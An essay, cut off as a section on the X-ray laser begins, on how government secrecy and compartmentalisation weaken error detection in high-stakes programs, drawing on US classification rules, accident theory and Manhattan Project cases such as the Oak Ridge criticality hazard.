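# How extreme secrecy affects error detection in high-stakes technology programs

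## How does official secrecy work, and where can it stop a mistake being corrected?

Official secrecy is the system of laws, markings and access rules a government uses to control who may know what about its defence, intelligence work and foreign relations. The United States does this mainly through classification, a legal marking that limits information to authorised people on national-security grounds. Governments have built nuclear weapons, military reactors, biological weapons and ciphers under such rules. An uncorrected mistake in these fields can kill many people or leave a country relying on something that does not work.

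People in large technical programs make mistakes constantly, and the programs mostly survive because someone finds the fault in time. For error detection to work, someone must notice a mistake or hazard, report it, and make it understood by a person who can fix it. Secrecy rules determine who can do any of this. They now matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a government could place the development of such models under the rules it applies to warheads. The American rules are public and unusually detailed, so they are a good place to begin.

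### Levels, clearances and need to know

Classification has a narrow official purpose, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes as lowering the chance that people or foreign nations obtain government-held information without authorisation and use it to harm the United States. The system's main text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force when the Information Security Oversight Office published its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office is a small unit of the National Archives that inspects how agencies classify information.

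The order sets three levels of classification, which differ only in the harm an official expects from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

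Few people are allowed to make that first decision. The oversight office counted 1,661 across 19 agencies in fiscal 2024. Everyone else classifies derivatively, by carrying over the marking from an older document or looking the topic up in a written classification guide. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, reports 53,425 new decisions and 52.8 million derivative ones in 2015, nearly a thousand to one. A careless guide can therefore lead to many bad classification decisions. The oversight office checked nine guides from three agencies, a small sample, and found eight deficient in some respect. Three of the nine gave no specific reasons for classifying, or left the real decision to whoever was using the guide. Complaints about overclassification also come from inside the system. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual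 Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) records its leaders discussing how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence.

To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level, and the government can withdraw it. *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (Aftergood, 2018) reported just over 4 million clearance holders at the end of fiscal 2016. Under the need-to-know rule, each of them can see only the classified information their job requires.

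That test is based on a person's assigned task, so it works well enough when managers can list in advance what someone will have to read, but poorly for detecting errors. An engineer who could recognise a hazard in the next building usually has no task that requires that building's drawings, and can hardly justify access by citing a hazard nobody has found yet.

The order does include safeguards against abuse. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Anyone with authorised access to information may challenge its classification, is protected from retribution for doing so, and can appeal to an interagency panel. Officials who knowingly or negligently classify information in breach of the rules face the same range of sanctions as those who leak it. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head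 can disclose classified information to people not otherwise eligible to see it.

These protections cover less than they seem to. Whether the ban applies depends on the official's purpose, so an official who classifies a reactor drawing to keep it from an enemy has obeyed the rule, even if the drawing contains an error that an outside engineer would have caught. A formal challenge has to come from someone who already has access to the information. An outsider can request a record's release, but must know enough about the record to ask for it.

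### Special access programs

A special access program is a classified program that limits access more tightly than the ordinary secrecy levels do. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013) lists special eligibility reviews, polygraph tests and cover among the measures used. Under the Obama administration's order, only a few of the most senior officials can create such a program. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules will not protect it.

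The number of people with access to a program must be "reasonably small", and this limit also applies to inspectors. An agency head can restrict access within the oversight office to its director and one other employee or, for the most sensitive programs, to the director alone.

The Defense Department's programs also differ in how much Congress hears about them. The department may admit that an acknowledged program exists. The existence of an unacknowledged program is itself classified, but the department must still tell Congress about it. For waived programs, the most closely held, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* says the Secretary of Defense can leave information out of the usual reports and give it only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee, a total of eight legislators according to FAS.

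Critics have long suspected that special access restrictions hide bad management as well as legitimate secrets. FAS points to the A-12, a naval aircraft that the Pentagon abandoned at a cost of billions, and to a House committee's conclusion in 1991 that the special access system was harming national security. FAS adds that the Pentagon has since run the programs in a more standardised way, but that it is impossible to say whether they have become more successful.

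### Restricted Data

Nuclear information has its own law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, regardless of who produced the data or where. Shapin recounts that people later described such knowledge as "born secret". Under the executive order, by contrast, information becomes secret when an official decides it should be, and only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced.

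The eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, now requires the Energy Department's director of classification to weigh new information against a list of criteria, and to leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy can still classify work produced without any government contract. They must do so in writing and announce the decision publicly, though without giving details.

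The same regulations forbid officials to classify information "bearing solely on" the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" makes this exemption narrow. The use of a fire-resistant pit (the fissile core of a warhead) is presumed to be unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are presumed to be secret. An outside engineer may learn that a safety feature exists but be unable to check from the drawings how well it would work. The hazards that most need expert scrutiny tend to involve the design itself, so the exemption does little to help outsiders examine them.

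### What a program hides, and from whom

A program can hide its designs from enemies, hide the work of each of its groups from the others, or hide its existence from the public. Programs often do all three, so it is easy to blame one kind of secrecy for the effects of another.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept the design from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. They also compartmentalised the work, so that each person knew only the part needed for their own task. Wellerstein guesses, as Shapin reports, that perhaps 1 per cent of the employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. The leaders hid the whole project from the public and from nearly all of Congress. As success neared, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, counted seven members of Congress who had official knowledge of the bomb. The leaders feared the enemy,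 but they also worried that politicians who learned of the cost might think the bomb a waste of money and cut off the funding.

Within days of Hiroshima, the US government published an official history of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report. Even physicists on the project learned from it much of what their colleagues in other specialities had been doing. The project's existence was now public and some of the secrecy within it had ended, but the details of the weapon stayed secret.

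Each kind of secrecy excludes different critics. Hiding a design excludes foreign and independent experts but still lets insiders check one another's work. Compartmentalisation stops insiders from doing that too. Hiding a project's existence excludes people who may know no physics but have a stake in the outcome, such as the legislators who approve the funding and the families who live downwind. A government could in principle keep a weapon's dimensions secret for fifty years while still publishing every accident at the factory that makes it.

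A serious argument for compartmentalisation is that it limits how much any one spy can give away. The forum essay *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* acknowledges this before criticising how the United States applied it. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied on the Manhattan Project for Moscow, handed over a great deal of design information but seems to have known little about plutonium production. His case can support either side, because compartmentalisation kept some information from him but he still did enormous harm.

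### The chain of error correction

For a mistake to be corrected, someone must notice it and report it, somebody with authority must understand the report, the organisation must fix the fault, and others who have the same fault must learn of it. If any of these five steps fails, the danger remains for someone. Modest weaknesses also add up. If each step independently succeeded four times in five, all five would succeed only about one time in three.

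People can notice a dangerous mistake only if they know enough to recognise the danger. *Nuclear accidents*, an essay about Jim Mahaffey's history of the subject, describes workers in nuclear materials plants who solved shop-floor problems with what they knew of industrial plumbing. When fissile material is in solution, the shape of the vessel helps determine whether a chain reaction starts, and too often the workers' repairs started one. The essay attributes these accidents to inadequate training and knowledge. Compartmentalisation can produce the same ignorance as a matter of policy, as it did among the wartime workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who enriched uranium without knowing what it was for.

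Reporting carries a legal risk in a classified program. An employee who wants to warn a colleague elsewhere must first establish that the colleague has the right clearance and a need to know. Getting this wrong, even through negligence, breaks the rules, and the sanctions can be as severe as removal from the post and loss of access. Losing access can end the career of someone who does only classified work. It is safer to tell one's own supervisor, but the supervisor may well be the person responsible for the fault. A whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command, takes the greater risk.

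Even when a report arrives, its recipients may not understand or believe it. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, found problems with the strategy of aiming nuclear weapons at Soviet forces. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, did not share its intelligence with them. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, this left the command overconfident in dismissing their work. Whether or not RAND was right, its analysts lacked the facts they needed to test their criticism, and the planners could always assume that those facts supported the strategy.

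Fixing mistakes takes time and money, and organisations tend to put it off until somebody outside insists. Secrecy leaves fewer outsiders who can insist. A legislator who has never heard of a program cannot delay its budget. The repair may also need help from outside the program, such as from a supplier who has to change a component without being told why.

Many disasters have a precursor, an earlier, smaller accident or test result that revealed the same fault. A precursor is useful only if news of it reaches other people with the same equipment, who may work in another compartment, service or country. Outsiders who try to assemble the record face the same obstacle. Mahaffey notes that the historian Chuck Hansen counted 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons; the documented total for 1945 to 1989 later reached 65. The Air Force presumably knew of more than Hansen did, and the two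 counts may define an accident differently. Even so, anyone who studied the published list for patterns was working with about half of the cases.

Secrecy may help with one step in correcting a mistake, which is discussing it frankly. People in a closed circle can admit a blunder without it reaching the newspapers, and they can argue over details that they couldn't discuss in public. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* recommends that critics press their ideas inside secure communities with clear boundaries. How well this works depends on who is in the circle and how much information each member can see.

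### Two illustrations in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a design contains a flaw and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of spotting it. If secrecy limits the review to ten people, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 100 reviewers, it is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%.

That calculation assumes that reviewers are independent, but reviewers who trained together are not. Turner, a sociologist of disasters, wrote that organisations coordinate by persuading their decision-makers to "all neglect the same kinds of consideration". If half of all flaws fall in a blind spot that every reviewer shares, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting any flaw in the other half, each reviewer's average chance of spotting a flaw is still 5%. Ten reviewers would then find the flaw about 33% of the time, and a hundred would find it about 50%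 of the time. Adding more reviewers with the same training cannot raise the figure above 50%, but adding one newcomer with a different background might.

Cleared review is checking by people outside the project team who have access to its secrets. Open review is checking by anyone competent who wishes to do it, because the material is public. Open review can draw on more people, and on people with different blind spots, but it guarantees neither. A public document may attract no competent readers, and a hundred outsiders with the same degree will share assumptions too. The organisers of a cleared panel can deliberately recruit for variety, so how far the two kinds of review differ should be measured rather than assumed.

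Secrecy can also hide a hazard when no single fact is alarming. Suppose one team has switched to a new solvent, another team's seals dissolve in it, and the two facts are held in different compartments. Only someone who knows both facts can see the hazard. If the program has 10 compartments, there are 45 possible pairs. Suppose ten people each have access to one pair, chosen at random. Each person has a 44/45 chance of lacking the right pair, so the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − (44/45)^10, or about 20%.

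Someone who has both facts may still miss the connection between them. If that person has only a 5% chance of seeing it, the program catches the hazard about 1% of the time. If each of the ten people had access to three compartments instead of two, each would hold three of the 45 pairs, and the chance that somebody has the right pair would rise to about 50%. The program would need 134 people to raise that chance to 95% without widening anyone's access.

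Random pairing is a simplification, and it errs in both directions. Managers grant access by task, so people tend to hold pairs of facts that somebody already knew were connected, while the dangerous pair is likely to be one that nobody had connected. On the other hand, most programs have a few people at the top who can see everything, though they usually lack the time to read it or a close knowledge of seals. The executive order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new.

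### Disasters that incubate unnoticed

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents. Sociologists who studied accidents found blind spots and divided knowledge in many organisations that had no secrets to keep from an enemy.

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Barry Turner compared the public inquiries into three disasters, including the slide of a coal-waste tip onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, and found the same features recurring. Institutions held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous, and a conspicuous problem drew attention away from a worse one. Officials neglected complaints from outsiders, handled information badly, broke regulations, and played down the danger as it emerged.

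Turner called the time before such a disaster its incubation period. Events that contradict accepted beliefs pile up while people miss or misread them. Then a trigger, often trivial, connects these events and reveals a hole in a defence people had trusted. The retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes Turner's remark that the three accidents had been incubating for years. It also quotes his observation that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise and which precautions they think necessary.

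Classification would make both conditions worse. It gives legal force to the official definition of a hazard, and it prevents almost all outside complaints because outsiders do not know what there is to complain about. Both effects can occur even if no one conceals anything in bad faith.

Nearly everything written about secrecy and accidents has a weakness in its method. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, pointed out that accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. If rigid beliefs and muddled information are also common in healthy organisations, finding them after an accident does little to show that they caused it. A list of secret programs that ended badly has the same weakness.

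### Secrecy without classification

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of the booster rockets, and engineers had known for years that the seals were being damaged. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. She had initially thought that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly broken the rules.

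Vaughan's account has two main parts, the normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy. In the first, engineers and managers saw an anomaly, flew the shuttle anyway, and gradually redefined the anomaly as normal as flights returned safely. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history volume, explains structural secrecy as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book for people who work on patient safety, describes knowledge scattered among silos, with a tendency toward secrecy inside each. Specialisation, hierarchy and the volume of paper kept people from seeing what their colleagues saw, without anyone having to classify a document.

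Critics think Vaughan is too lenient on the managers. The evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers who knew the seals best argued against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. On that reading, the warning got most of the way up the chain before managers rejected it. Something similar happened in 2003, when foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Cameras recorded the strike, and worried engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage. Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that managers turned the request down. The shuttle broke up on its return.

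NASA, a civilian agency watched by Congress and the press, lost two crews because of communication barriers between departments. A disaster inside a secret program therefore does not show that secrecy caused it, because the same failure might have happened in an open program. A fair test has to identify what classification added to these ordinary barriers.

Vaughan's work also casts doubt on one remedy in the executive order, the sanctions for classifying a document to hide an error. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that deterrence through punishment assumes managers weigh the consequences and then choose to misbehave. The sanctions rely on this kind of deterrence, so they may restrain an official who knows there is an error to hide, but they do nothing about one who sincerely believes that all is well.

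### Normal accidents, high reliability and Sagan's test

Perrow's own theory is more pessimistic than Turner's. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them. These technologies are both interactively complex, meaning that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand at the time, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow expected such technologies to have occasional "system accidents" as a normal consequence of their structure. But he thought most accidents stem from one major failure that somebody could have prevented.

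The case of the solvent and the seals is a small system accident in Perrow's sense. It shows where secrecy would do harm, because compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who can foresee the physical interactions in a plant without changing the interactions themselves. The theory is hard to apply precisely, though. The second edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed, argued that complexity and coupling are difficult to use in analysis and probably not independent.

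A group of researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick countered that some organisations run very dangerous technology for years with remarkably few accidents. They set out to learn how, often using aircraft carriers and air traffic control as cases. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features this school emphasises, including redundant channels of communication and decision-making, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses.

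A secret program can have some of the features that the high-reliability school links to safety. Classification does not prevent military units from drilling hard and selecting their people carefully. But redundant communication and learning from near misses both require information to cross the boundaries that compartmentalisation maintains. If the high-reliability school is right, a secret program can be safe, but it has to work against its own security rules to do so.

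Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Reliability is also different from safety. A missile that launches every time someone presses the button is perfectly reliable, but it is unsafe if someone can press the button by mistake.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The forces were a hard case for Perrow's theory because they had money, discipline and the close attention of national leaders, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of "close calls".

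Strategic Air Command kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether a sudden loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had crashed into the radar and a bomb had detonated, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with Thule and detected a nuclear explosion there, the same signs they would have expected from an attack. The planners had added redundancy, as the high-reliability school advises, but this also created a new way for the warning system to fail.

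Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, but the evidence does not settle the matter. None of the 65 documented accidents caused a nuclear explosion. A defender of the high-reliability view can argue that the weapons' safety features worked every time. Sagan's side can answer that luck could have produced the same record, and that a few decades is too short a period to tell which explanation is right. People outside the system could not have tested the two explanations much sooner. Some of Sagan's most important evidence concerned the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and his book came out thirty-one years later.

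## Did compartmentalisation make the Manhattan Project less safe?

General Groves enforced compartmentalisation strictly throughout the Manhattan Project, which some people now propose as a model for AI development. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Groves feared that an enemy spy network could piece the project together from stray phrases and place names. He also believed that specialists did better work when they stuck to their own task. The secrecy had to cover a large workforce. Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the project employed about a thousandth of the American population at its peak.

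### The bargain at Los Alamos

Many of the scientists who came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had already done war research under the usual military system, and it had convinced them that dividing up information inside a laboratory did harm. According to the laboratory's official record, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), that system suited bomb design especially badly because physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems together. A need-to-know rule requires a list of those problems, but nobody could list many of them until the work was well under way.

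The Army and the scientists reached a compromise. The Army got a fenced laboratory on a remote mesa, with tight limits on travel and on contact with outside friends. In return, the scientists could talk freely inside the fence, and their director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, took charge of security policy so that no officer would control what they told each other.

The most contested part of the bargain was a weekly colloquium, open to everyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Regular attendees would get a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Hawkins and colleagues concede that it was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds and seemed to be the greatest hazard to military security. Speakers sometimes left out quantities to reduce the risk. Oppenheimer kept the colloquium going because it gave the staff a sense of common effort and responsibility.

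Goldberg (1995) defends Groves in *Groves and the Scientists*, observing that later histories made much of the scientists' virtuoso performance, especially at Los Alamos. Goldberg argued that Groves understood their work was crucial but only one of many critical components. This is a fair point about scale. Compartmentalisation exasperated a few hundred physicists, but it may still have suited an industrial workforce many times larger, most of whom needed no nuclear physics for their jobs. It caused trouble when an industrial job unexpectedly required some knowledge of nuclear physics.

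### The green water at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope that could make a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. The best-known account of what nearly went wrong there comes from Richard Feynman, then a very junior physicist at Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, told some thirty years later, he recalled that the Oak Ridge staff could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, however many instructions Los Alamos sent them. The physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and watch them work. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all information from Los Alamos in one place.

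Segrè insisted on going to the plant, where he saw men wheeling a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they meant to handle the purified uranium in the same way. When they said yes, he asked, "Won't it explode?" The idea was new to them. According to Feynman, the Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

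The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, saw that the plant would never hold that much in purified form, and concluded that there was no risk. But it misjudged the effect of water. A chain reaction continues if the neutrons from each fission cause, on average, at least one more. The neutrons start out fast, and in a small lump of uranium too many of them escape before they split another nucleus. Water slows them down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a far smaller amount can sustain a chain reaction.

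Hawkins and colleagues report an early Los Alamos calculation that put the critical mass for a bomb with a heavy uranium casing at 15 kilograms. In water, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction is roughly 0.8 kilograms, about a twentieth as much. Feynman remembered the ratio as a hundredth. He also talked of the plant blowing up, which was an exaggeration. As Ord explains, a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before the reaction could finish. A burst of radiation that killed people nearby was more likely.

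Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely accumulate, one for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder. The physicist who was supposed to deliver the results caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. He found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in large lots in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stacks might count as one.

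The remedies were simple. The plant could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and space the boxes out according to certain rules. A colonel wanted Feynman to hand over the rules without the reasons. Feynman answered that people could not follow them without understanding how the rules worked. As Oppenheimer had told him to, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes and then agreed.

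Feynman then explained neutrons to a room full of engineers, who had never heard any of the material, though it was elementary at Los Alamos. They set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. When Feynman came back some months later, two engineers rushed him through the blueprints of a building designed so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. He could not read the drawings and did not know whether a certain symbol meant a valve or a window. To find out, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was right, though he had found the flaw by accident.

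### How good is the evidence?

Feynman loved a good story and this one flatters him, but Segrè's recollections support part of it. Segrè also recalled that compartmentalisation had kept the Oak Ridge chemists from considering the danger, and that an inspection had found several places that were outright dangerous. In his version of how it began, however, Oppenheimer sent him and a colleague, Richard Dodson, to look for this very hazard, with orders to reveal nothing secret. The two versions are partly compatible, since Feynman also describes Oppenheimer ordering an inspection after the first alarm. If Segrè's memory is more accurate, somebody at Los Alamos had already thought of the danger, and luck played a smaller part than Feynman described.

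Both men were Los Alamos physicists, so neither was neutral about a policy that physicists disliked. The official history, written within two years of the war, supports their account of the background. In it, Hawkins and colleagues say that isolating Los Alamos from the rest of the project was a basic policy of the Army's Manhattan District, and that the laboratory obtained the contacts it needed only after "the most earnest representations". The laboratory's governing board urged it to keep a full-time representative at Oak Ridge. In November 1943 the Army agreed that Oppenheimer could visit.

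Ignorance had thus exposed the plant to a hazard that its staff could have learned to recognise in an afternoon. It is harder to say how much safer full knowledge would have made the plant. The world's first four criticality accidents (unintended chain reactions) all happened at Los Alamos, among the best-informed people in the project. Two of them killed someone. In another, in June 1945, water seeped between blocks of enriched uranium, the same effect that Segrè had worried about. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes how lessons from the four accidents helped to shape later experiments.

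The comparison is unfair to Los Alamos, because its experimenters brought material close to the critical point on purpose. Still, knowing the physics was not enough to prevent accidents. In June 1958, long after Oak Ridge had learned how water affects neutrons, uranium solution collected in a drum at its Y-12 plant and started a chain reaction that irradiated several workers. Compartmentalisation had kept necessary safety knowledge from workers, but other protections could fail even where that knowledge was available.

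### What the computing group did once it knew

Feynman's other story is about output, and in this case someone has checked the numbers. Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to simulate the implosion that would compress the plutonium in a bomb. Young soldiers whom the Army had picked for their technical ability did much of the work. The Army told them nothing, so they punched and sorted cards without knowing what the numbers meant. Feynman, who took over the group early in 1945, had Oppenheimer get special permission for a lecture on the purpose of the work.

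By Feynman's account, the group finished three problems in the nine months before the change and nine in the three months after it, a ninefold increase in the rate. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports, from the laboratory's side, fewer than one simulation a month before the change and 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. Both accounts give a rate of three a month after the change.

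The cause is less certain. Archer credits a large part of the gain to running up to three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours, so a single problem did not speed up as much as the totals suggest. The group also had a new supervisor. Feynman says that Stanley Frankel, who had set up the system, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone. Better multiplying machines had come into use in November 1944, months before the jump, so they cannot explain much of it. Archer says it was the soldiers who found the improvements, after they knew the purpose of the work. Nobody ran a second group that was kept ignorant of the purpose, so I would not put a number on the effect of the lecture alone.

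The soldiers also got better at dealing with mistakes. Previously, when a machine slipped or somebody entered a wrong number, they went back and ran the whole deck again. Then the group noticed that an error in one card affected only its neighbours in the next cycle, and then their neighbours, so it spread slowly through the deck. They took a small deck of about ten cards around the error, ran it quickly through the machines until it caught up with the full deck of fifty, and swapped in the corrected cards. They probably would not have devised this method if they had thought of the cards as meaningless numbers.

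### Hanford and Philadelphia

Production workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, worked under the same secrecy rule as those at Oak Ridge. The rule could extend to the name of the material a worker handled, and a worker who does not know what a substance is cannot look up its dangers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* records that Wilcox, a trained chemist at Y-12, could refer to uranium only by the code name "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment.

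Hanford's designers fared better because, despite compartmentalisation, a physicist shared the relevant knowledge with them before they fixed the design. In a National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, a veteran of the project describes how the physicist John Wheeler went to DuPont's home in Wilmington and taught its engineers about the reactors. Wheeler worried constantly that some product of fission would absorb neutrons and choke the reaction. He did not foresee the one that did this when the first large reactor started up, but his worrying had led DuPont to build in spare capacity. Wheeler and the physicist Enrico Fermi each diagnosed the fault almost at once, and the engineers had the spare capacity they needed.

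The project's worst known chemical accident happened in Philadelphia, where the Navy was testing thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium with heat. In late August 1944 ten soldiers at Oak Ridge volunteered to help. Y-12's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013) says they learned only that the job was very dangerous, the process was untried, and the work would help win the war. On 2 September a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded and broke nearby steam pipes. The gas and steam formed hydrofluoric acid, which killed two chemists, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, and injured three soldiers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Peter Newport Bragg, Jr.* reports that Bragg had been trying to unclog a tube and that the cloud spread over much of the Navy Yard.

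Haste and untried equipment are enough to explain this accident. Groves had given a contractor 90 days to build a full-sized plant at Oak Ridge using the same process, and it began operating two weeks after the explosion. The two men who died were chemists and presumably knew what was in the pipes. Secrecy did more harm to the volunteers' consent, since they could not weigh a danger that nobody had described to them. It may also have affected their medical care. Hydrofluoric acid burns need specific treatment, so the hospital needed to know the cause, but it is unclear from Y-12's account whether it did. The soldier who dragged the victims out received a medal that he could not mention until 1946, and the Navy honoured Bragg only in 1993, after a survivor had told the story in the *Washington Post*.

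### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

A very small, closed group correctly answered the project's gravest question. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley, California; Hawkins and colleagues list nine people, including Oppenheimer. They spent much of their time on Edward Teller's idea for a weapon that would use the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei. The idea also raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen to fuse, and that the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere.

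Fusion in the heated air would die out if the air radiated energy away faster than the fusion released it. Physicists satisfied themselves that this would happen before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, one of the Berkeley group, set out the full argument with two colleagues in a report dated August 1946. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* judges that their analysis fairly definitively refuted the danger.

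The same paper is more critical of how people described the remaining risk. Konopinski and his colleagues acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because their argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number.

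The Berkeley theorists had conditions that the chemists at Oak Ridge lacked. They could see the entire problem, it lay within their own field, and they could tell each other bluntly when an argument was wrong. Small closed groups do not always work so well. Ord recounts that the early American program went two years without considering the fast neutrons that a uranium bomb requires, until the British pointed out the omission. When the British sent over their main report, the head of the American committee, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Berkeley theorists also could not determine from physics whether a "distant probability" was acceptable to everyone else at risk, and nobody outside the project had the chance to say.

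### What the secrecy bought

The security record is mixed. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes the project's declassified history, which records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several southern clergymen who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The total therefore reflects how zealously investigators pursued leaks as well as how carelessly people talked.

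As far as historians know, Germany and Japan learned nothing that helped them. The Soviet Union, then an ally, learned a great deal, and Ord calls its spying a dramatic success. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon, counts security breaches among the causes of the nuclear rivalry that followed the war.

Congress was easier to keep out. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, congressional leaders agreed to secret budgets with no legislative oversight. The project cost about $2 billion. Legislators would probably not have spotted the problem with the green water themselves, but they might have asked who was responsible for safety at Oak Ridge, or about the experiments on people that the project's doctors had begun and officials continued to conceal after the war.

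Groves's best evidence for compartmentalisation is the case of Klaus Fuchs, whose spying did the most damage on the subject that scientists discussed freely at Los Alamos. Restrictions on sharing information between sites probably limited what one spy could give away.

That argument does little to justify what happened at Oak Ridge, because the knowledge its chemists lacked was hardly a secret. Fermi had published his discovery of the power of slow neutrons in 1934, and by 1939 physicists had reported in open journals that slow neutrons split uranium-235. Groves could have had someone teach the plant's chemists this and the rules for spacing boxes without telling them how to build a bomb.

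## What happened to bad news inside later secret weapons programs?

The Oak Ridge chemists could not report the danger in their plant because they did not know about it. In later American weapons programs, insiders saw that something was wrong and told their superiors, but their warnings stalled for months or years. This happened to a physicist who thought policymakers were hearing inflated claims about an X-ray laser, to engineers who thought older nuclear bombs were unsafe in a fire, and to analysts who saw that a secret Navy aircraft was far over budget.

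### The X-ray laser

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a search for a defence against Soviet missiles. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, was working on one candidate, a device that would turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams of X-rays and aim them at missiles in flight. Livermore could test it only with underground nuclear explosions, and the results were secret.

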